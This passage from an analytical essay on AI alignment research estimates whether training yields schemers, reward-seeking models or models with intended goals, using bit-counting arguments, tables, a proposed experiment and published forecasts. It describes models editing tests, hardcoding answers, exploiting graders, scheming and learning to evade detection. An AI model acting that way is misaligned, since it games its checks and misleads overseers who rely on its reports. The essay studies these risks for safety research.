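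In the comments, one of the researchers suggested an explanation. The narrow solution needs something like a gate that checks whether a question is medical, and any failure of the gate produces a large loss. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the general solution always gives the expected word a probability of 0.8. Its average loss is −ln(0.8) ≈ 0.22. The narrow solution gives the word a probability of 0.9 in 98% of cases, but only 0.001 in the 2% of cases where the gate fails. Its average loss is about 0.24, which is higher even though it does better in 98% of cases.

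A commenter asked why the gate would fail, since models are good at recognizing medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. Another thought that models find it easier to change personality than to learn a conditional rule. They added that gaming one's training could count as a personality, even though it leads to conditional behavior, such as cheating on hard problems and behaving well on easy ones.

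If each exception to following the user needs its own gate, and gates are hard to learn, that gives some support to the view that one goal about the grader is easier to learn than following the user with a long list of exceptions. But it also favors following the user over a kludge, and it may count against scheming, because a schemer needs to check whether to keep playing along.

This result may not extend to goals that track the grader. The general solution had an advantage partly because the model already had an efficient representation of being harmful, and the researchers don't know why pretraining produced one. Nobody has shown that "what my grader rewards" has an equally efficient representation. The general solution also fit the training examples better, so the experiment doesn't separate how easily training forms a disposition from how much that disposition helps the model fit the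 examples.

### A comparison of goals with equal value

The same difficulty affects the studies of goals about the grader. Anthropic's training rewarded the model for exploiting reward models' supposed biases in ways users wouldn't want, so a model with a goal about users would have scored worse. Redwood's models were given tests that honest code couldn't pass, but they could pass by editing the tests. For o3, we don't know how often the grader rewarded something other than what users wanted. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether a goal about the model or a goal about the world would form more easily if both earned the same reward.

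Researchers could test this by adapting the method of contrasting beliefs. They would use fake documents to teach a pretrained model about three parties:

- a grader that scores this model's work
- a grader that scores a different company's model
- a client that uses this model's finished code but never scores it

Each of the three parties would have preferences on 40 neutral matters of coding style, such as how to name variables, with three options for each. All three would prefer the same option on 30 of these, and each would prefer a different one on the other ten.

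The researchers would then reward the model for using the shared preferences on the first 30 matters. The model could earn full reward by learning a goal that points to any of the three parties, or by learning 30 separate habits. Its behavior on the remaining ten matters would show which it had learned. If it consistently followed its own grader, it would have distinguished that grader from the other one. If it followed both graders equally often, and more often than the client, its goal would seem to be about grading in general. If it followed the client, it would have a goal about someone in the outside world. A model with only habits should not consistently follow any party.

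The documents about each party would have to be equally long and believable. The researchers would also need to swap the parties' preferences between copies of the model, so that a liking for a particular option wasn't mistaken for loyalty to a party. They should repeat the training many times with different random seeds. If 80 runs produced a pointer to the client and 20 produced a pointer to the model's own grader, the odds would be four to one. Assuming each extra bit halves a goal's chances, that is a difference of two bits.

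A large difference would be harder to measure this way, because a goal with a ten-bit disadvantage would appear only about once in a thousand runs. But the researchers could also train some copies to follow the grader and others to follow the client on a few of the ten disputed matters. They could then use the measures of efficiency and stability from the work on misalignment to compare how large a change each goal required and how well it withstood noise. Finally, they could return to training on only the 30 shared preferences and see whether copies that followed the grader began to follow the client, or the reverse.

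Much of the material for such an experiment already exists. The documents from the grader-gap study are public, and *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a version of Anthropic's model that other researchers can use.

Pretraining would still be a problem, since a model might follow the client only because it has read more about clients than about graders. Researchers could control how often each party appears in the data by training small models from scratch. They could also show the model its score in some runs and hide it in others, to test whether a goal about reward forms more easily when the model can see its reward.

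## What the arguments predict about the mix of goals

A "mix" of goals can mean the chance that a training run yields each kind of model, or the blend of drives inside one model. Suppose researchers trained the coding agent 100 times with different random seeds and, on average, the agents sided with the grader in 20% of its conflicts with the user. It could be that 20 runs produced agents that always side with the grader and 80 produced agents that never do, or that every run produced an agent that sides with the grader a fifth of the time.

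### Chances across runs and blends within a model

Arguments that count goals or compare their lengths in bits treat training as something like a random draw, so they are mainly about how likely a training run is to produce each kind of model. Arguments about what reward reinforces are mainly about the mix of goals within one model, since each update can strengthen several drives at once. Even if training is a million times as likely to produce a schemer as a reward-seeker, each model's drive to scheme need not be a million times as strong as its drive for reward. Hubinger suggests that his analysis would also describe the proportions in a blended model, but that is an extra assumption.

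A blend of two goals needs two pointers and a way of choosing between them, so if training strongly favors goals with short descriptions, blends are less likely in general.

In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) distinguishes two ways to combine goals. In a weighted compromise, the agent cares about both goals at once and trades them off, like someone who gives a tenth of their income to charity. In an if-else compromise, it pursues one goal in some contexts and the other elsewhere. Kokotajlo's example is a corporation that maximizes profit but would switch to disaster relief if a disaster happened in front of it. If it weighed the two goals, it would already donate some of its profits.

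We could tell a weighted compromise from an if-else one in the coding agent by changing how much reward is at stake. A weighted agent would abandon the user's goal once the reward for doing so was large enough, whereas an if-else agent would switch goals only when the context changed. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions a model studied at Anthropic that tried to exploit its reward on coding tasks but behaved as intended in chat, which looks like an if-else compromise.

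### Prior weight times success in training

Mallen and Shlegeris's comparison with Bayesian inference suggests a way to combine the considerations. Suppose a kind of model has N possible goals, each of which takes K bits to specify and earns an average reward of R. Then we can write

weight of the kind = N × 2^(−K) × 2^(S × R)

where S is how strongly training selects for reward, in bits per unit of reward. If S is zero, only the prior matters. As S grows, goals that earn less reward drop out, and the prior decides among those that remain. We don't know N, K or S for any real model, so the formula is useful only for seeing which assumptions matter.

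For illustration, suppose every pointer costs 50 bits. There are 2^30 long-term goals about the world that would motivate scheming and 2^4 fitness-seeking goals, and all of them earn full reward. The weights are then:

- schemers: 2^30 × 2^(−50) = 2^(−20)
- fitness-seekers: 2^4 × 2^(−50) = 2^(−46)

Schemers are 2^26, or about 67 million, times as likely. But a schemer also needs a rule for when to stop seeking reward, and each bit of that rule halves its advantage. If the rule takes 26 bits, the two kinds are equally likely. Here is how other changes affect the odds:

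| Change to the original example | Odds of a schemer against a fitness-seeker |
|---|---|
| None | 67 million to 1 |
| The extra rule takes 26 bits | 1 to 1 |
| Every pointer takes 500 bits | 67 million to 1 |
| Fitness-seeking pointers take only 24 bits | 1 to 1 |
| Only 2^19 goals would motivate scheming | 33,000 to 1 |
| The extra rule takes 26 bits, but each bit lowers the odds by only 10% | 4.3 million to 1 |
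| Schemers earn 0.001 less reward, and S is 1,000 | 34 million to 1 |

Pointer length doesn't matter if it is the same for every goal. The result depends mostly on how many goals we count and how large the penalty for the extra rule is. A weaker preference for simplicity makes schemers more likely here, because it shrinks that penalty without reducing the number of goals.

Belrose and Pope would reject the count of 2^30 goals. Even if we accept counting goals this way, some are hard to classify as about the model or about the world. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* describes a model that wants reward for a larger "self", such as all models with the same weights. Its goal is about reward, like a fitness-seeker's, but it may have a reason to give up reward now to get more later, like a schemer.

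### Three ways training could choose

The formula assumes that training samples goals in proportion to their weight. Training might instead find the single simplest solution, or follow whichever changes improve reward fastest. The table compares these three possibilities, assuming that the schemer's extra rule takes 10 bits and adding a kludge of four drives, each with its own 50-bit pointer. The last column gives the share of early attempts that each kind of reasoning drives.

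| | Number of versions | Bits per version | Share of early attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kludge | 2^40 | 200 | 98.9% |
| Fitness-seeker | 2^4 | 50 | 1% |
| Schemer | 2^30 | 60 | 0.1% |

Assume that all three could eventually earn full reward.

*Sampling by prior weight* favors schemers. Their total weight is 2^(−30), compared with 2^(−46) for fitness-seekers and 2^(−160) for kludges.

*Taking the simplest solution* favors fitness-seekers, because 50 bits is less than 60 and the number of versions no longer counts. But this result depends on every pointer having the same length. Suppose instead that the network's 2^50 concepts are in a numbered list, with both kinds of goal scattered through it at random. The first of the 2^30 schemer goals should appear at around position 2^20, so pointing to it takes about 20 bits, and the extra rule brings the total to 30. The first of the 16 fitness-seeking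 goals should appear at around position 2^46, so pointing to it takes about 46 bits. Schemers are then simpler by 16 bits, the same advantage they had under sampling. This fits Hubinger's view that the two methods roughly agree.

*Following the steepest improvement* favors the kludge. Suppose that attempts driven by the kludge earn an average reward of 0.7 at first, while those driven by reasoning about reward or by scheming earn 0.9. In the equations of *Physics of RL*, with all learnabilities set to 1, the slope for improving the existing drives is 0.989 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.21. The slope for reasoning about reward more often is its share of attempts times its advantage over the average, or about 0.002, and the same calculation for scheming gives about 0.0002. Gradient descent therefore mostly improves the drives the agent already has, and once they earn 0.9, reasoning about reward and scheming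 no longer have an advantage.

If faulty tests kept the kludge from scoring above 0.8, reasoning about the grader would eventually spread. It would start out ten times as common as scheming, and Geodesic's "rich-get-richer" effect would widen the gap.

So the same assumptions can favor schemers, fitness-seekers or kludges, depending on how training selects among motives. Mallen and Shlegeris think we should predict motives as if sampling from a distribution that combines priors with success in training. But they find strong path dependence somewhat plausible, and say their model would be of little help if it occurs. In their example, training penalizes an agent a few times for a particular way of cheating, and the agent never tries it again, even though a subtler version would have raised its reward.

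### Why goals that earn less reward can survive

The comparison so far leaves out the goal that developers intended, which earns less reward whenever the grader is wrong. Suppose the coding agent's intended goal, following the user, earns 0.05 less reward on average than fitness-seeking but is initially 2^20 times as likely. Pretraining and the developers' written instructions could both give it such a lead by making it salient. If S is 100, the lower reward divides these odds by only 2^5, and the intended goal stays far ahead. If S is 1,000, it divides them by 2^50, and fitness-seeking becomes about a billion times as likely as the intended goal. The two are equally likely when S is 400.

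Mallen and Shlegeris expect even dangerously capable AIs to fall short of maximum reward, because developers won't train them hard enough to reach it. They expect more reinforcement learning to weaken the influence of pretraining, but it won't remove every bias. For example, if unused rules tend to decay during training, they will decay further with more of it.

A conflict between the user and the grader may also be too rare to matter. Kokotajlo points out that training has a finite number of steps. If the two disagree in one attempt in 100,000, a run of a million attempts contains about ten disagreements. Training may end before the agent learns to side with the grader, even if it eventually would have.

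*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* makes a related argument about DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model. A few megabytes of transcripts are enough to teach a base model to reason this way, which suggests that reinforcement learning added little information compared with pretraining. Most of that information was probably about better ways to do mathematics and programming. The essay estimates that getting the model to try hard and use what it already knew took at most a few kilobytes.

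But one kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, enough for 160 pointers of 50 bits each, so the small amount of information doesn't rule out a new goal. The essay's author has another reason to doubt that training would produce a schemer. Models often can't guess how developers will grade them, so learning the right way of trying may be easier than reasoning about the grader.

Training can also remove a conflict without replacing the goal. If the coding agent loses reward for refusing to write the expected answers into its code, gradient descent might make it believe that its developers want hardcoded answers, as Mallen and Shlegeris note.

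Kokotajlo describes other ways the goal might survive. The agent's concept of honesty might loosen until it no longer gets in the way, or the agent might learn not to think about the conflict, like an employee who avoids asking whether the company still serves its mission. Gradient descent might also be unable to get from the current weights to ones that would score higher.

### What should change the mix

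Developers can change both parts of the calculation. The next table gives the predicted effect of five changes on how common or influential each kind of goal is, assuming everything else stays the same.

| Change in training | Intended goals | Kludges | Fitness-seekers | Schemers | Who argues for this | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More varied environments | Fall if graders' mistakes also vary | Fall | Rise | Rise relative to kludges | Mallen and Shlegeris; *Physics of RL* for fitness-seekers | Simulations |
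| Penalties on long reasoning | Rise relative to schemers | Rise | Fall relative to kludges | Fall most | Mallen and Shlegeris; Carlsmith on schemers | Proposed experiment |
| More accurate reward | Rise | Lose unintended drives | Lose their advantage over intended goals | Lose the same advantage | Mallen and Shlegeris; Redwood Research | Indirect |
| Instructions that permit reward hacking | Rise | Lose unintended drives | Fall | May fall | Redwood Research | Researchers have tried the technique, but its effect on the whole mix is unclear |
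| Selection against visible reward-seeking | Rise if inspection is accurate | Fall if their misbehavior is visible | Shift from wanting reward to wanting influence | Rise relative to reward-seekers | Redwood Research | One partial observation |

Penalties on long reasoning may do little to reduce scheming if the reasoning behind a scheme is short. Suppose a penalty lowers the coding agent's reward by 0.1 for a 5,000-word chain of thought, and 50 of those words are about scheming. Removing those 50 words would raise the reward by only 0.001. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* proposes starting with a model that schemes briefly before its normal reasoning, then giving it about as much reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1-Zero received. Its author gives a 75% chance that a mild length penalty would not train the scheming away.

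With more accurate reward, a model with the intended goal would get as much reward as a fitness-seeker or a schemer, but those two wouldn't get less. Which goal training produced would then depend on inductive bias. Indirect evidence comes from training with less accurate reward. Two models became more sensitive to their grader after they learned to cheat on tests that honest code couldn't pass, although one changed much less than the other.

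Inoculation prompting, which gives the model instructions that permit reward hacking, could achieve something similar without fixing the grader. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers this promising but says it is unclear how well the method protects the intended goal. It suggests adding a smaller amount of training without such instructions, on tasks where developers trust the grader, so that the model gets some direct practice at behaving well under ordinary instructions.

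Rejecting models that visibly seek reward can raise the share with intended goals while making the remaining problems harder to detect. Suppose 100 training runs produce 40 models with intended goals, 50 reward-seekers and 10 schemers. Developers' tests reject 5% of the models with intended goals, 90% of the reward-seekers and 10% of the schemers. That leaves 38 models with intended goals, 5 reward-seekers and 9 schemers. The share with intended goals rises from 40% to 73%, but the share of schemers also rises, from 10% to 17%.

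This example assumes that developers discard the models they reject. If they train against the warning signs instead, they may turn a visible reward-seeker into something harder to detect. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that such a model might learn to distrust honest tests or begin to care about keeping its influence. Mallen and Shlegeris think that training against tests closely resembling the developers' own made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat better at recognizing evaluations. This is evidence for part of the mechanism, but it doesn't show that the model acquired a new goal.

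*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* had trouble telling fitness-seekers and schemers apart, so the predictions for each would be hard to check even with many trained models.

### Published forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland wrote the most detailed published forecast, which accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid progress toward superintelligence. They tried to predict the goals of Agent-3, an imagined AI that can do the work of a research engineer. For each type of goal, they gave the probability that it would feature prominently in a true account of what drives Agent-3's behavior.

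| Type of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies and instrumentally useful goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| An if-else compromise | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| A weighted compromise | 40% | 90% | 80% |

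These probabilities allow for blends of goals, so they can add up to more than 100%. The first six rows sum to 260% for Kokotajlo and 250% for each of the others, so each author expected, on average, about two and a half of these types to matter in the same model.

They disagreed most about reward, for which Kokotajlo's figure is ten times Larsen's. Kokotajlo gives both the familiar argument that the best way to get reinforced is to try to and the familiar reply that few humans are obsessed with their own reinforcement.

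The case for proxies includes an experiment in which a small network was trained to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top-right area during training, and the network later went past cheese in other places to reach that area. The row "Proxies and instrumentally useful goals" also covers drives for knowledge, resources and power, so it includes both goals about the model and goals about the world. For example, curiosity can be entirely about the world, while a model's drive to increase its own power is about the model.

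In the scenario, Agent-3 has a distorted version of its written goals, and its successor, Agent-4, comes to want instrumentally useful things for their own sake. Kokotajlo describes how this might happen. A model at first gathers information and resources because they help it to be a good assistant. Working this out every time uses computation, so training gradually removes the step, and the model ends up wanting information and resources as ends. Mallen similarly argues that unused parts of a scheme would decay, but there the result is a reward-seeker. The goals that remain after the unnecessary steps disappear depend on which means were useful throughout training.

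In an interview on an AI safety podcast, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland recalled giving the scenario's particular outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and said that any specific prediction about an AI's goals would be unlikely to come true. The authors had listed the hypotheses because they didn't know which goals to choose. They also imagined Agent-4 reflecting on its competing drives and trying to reconcile them, much as people do when they think about philosophy. If models do this, the mix of goals that training produces may not last.

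Lifland thinks a better forecast might begin with priors and inductive biases, then estimate how much selection pressure developers can apply. He suspects that most of the difficulty is in working out how each kind of pressure changes the model's goals. A detailed simulation of AI development wouldn't help much without knowing this.

Other forecasts concern only scheming, and they assume different conditions. They range from Wheaton's figure of less than 1% to Hubinger's rough 80% for reinforcement learning in complex environments. Two others fall in between:

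- Carlsmith gives about 25%, if developers use baseline methods to train goal-directed AIs that are capable of scheming.
- The author of *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* gives about 15% for the first AIs that can speed up alignment research tenfold, down from a guess of about 25% for 2022. This figure allows for whatever precautions developers might take.

The last author gives three reasons for the lower figure. Pretraining on human text should make a model's reasoning mostly benign. The same weights produce both a model's short answers and its long chains of thought, so good behavior in one should carry over to the other. Finally, the rewards developers currently use don't strongly favor scheming over other ways to score well.

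A commenter objected that in many environments, the late o3 checkpoint tried at great length to guess what its reward looked like. The author replied that the examples came from environments whose prompts pointed toward scheming, and agreed to limit the original claim to regular training environments. The commenter suspected that DeepSeek-R1 doesn't scheme because it has no hidden goals to scheme for. This would explain how a model could reason constantly about reward without being a schemer.

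In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen considers fitness-seekers more likely than classic schemers early on, partly because misbehavior in current models increasingly looks like fitness-seeking. He doesn't expect these models to have only one kind of goal, and thinks much of the risk comes from AIs that are partly fitness-seeking and otherwise benign. He is less sure that fitness-seeking will persist in AIs capable of taking over, because competition and reflection may favor more ambitious goals. The mix could also change during deployment if one copy of a model adopts a long-term goal and spreads it to others through shared memory.
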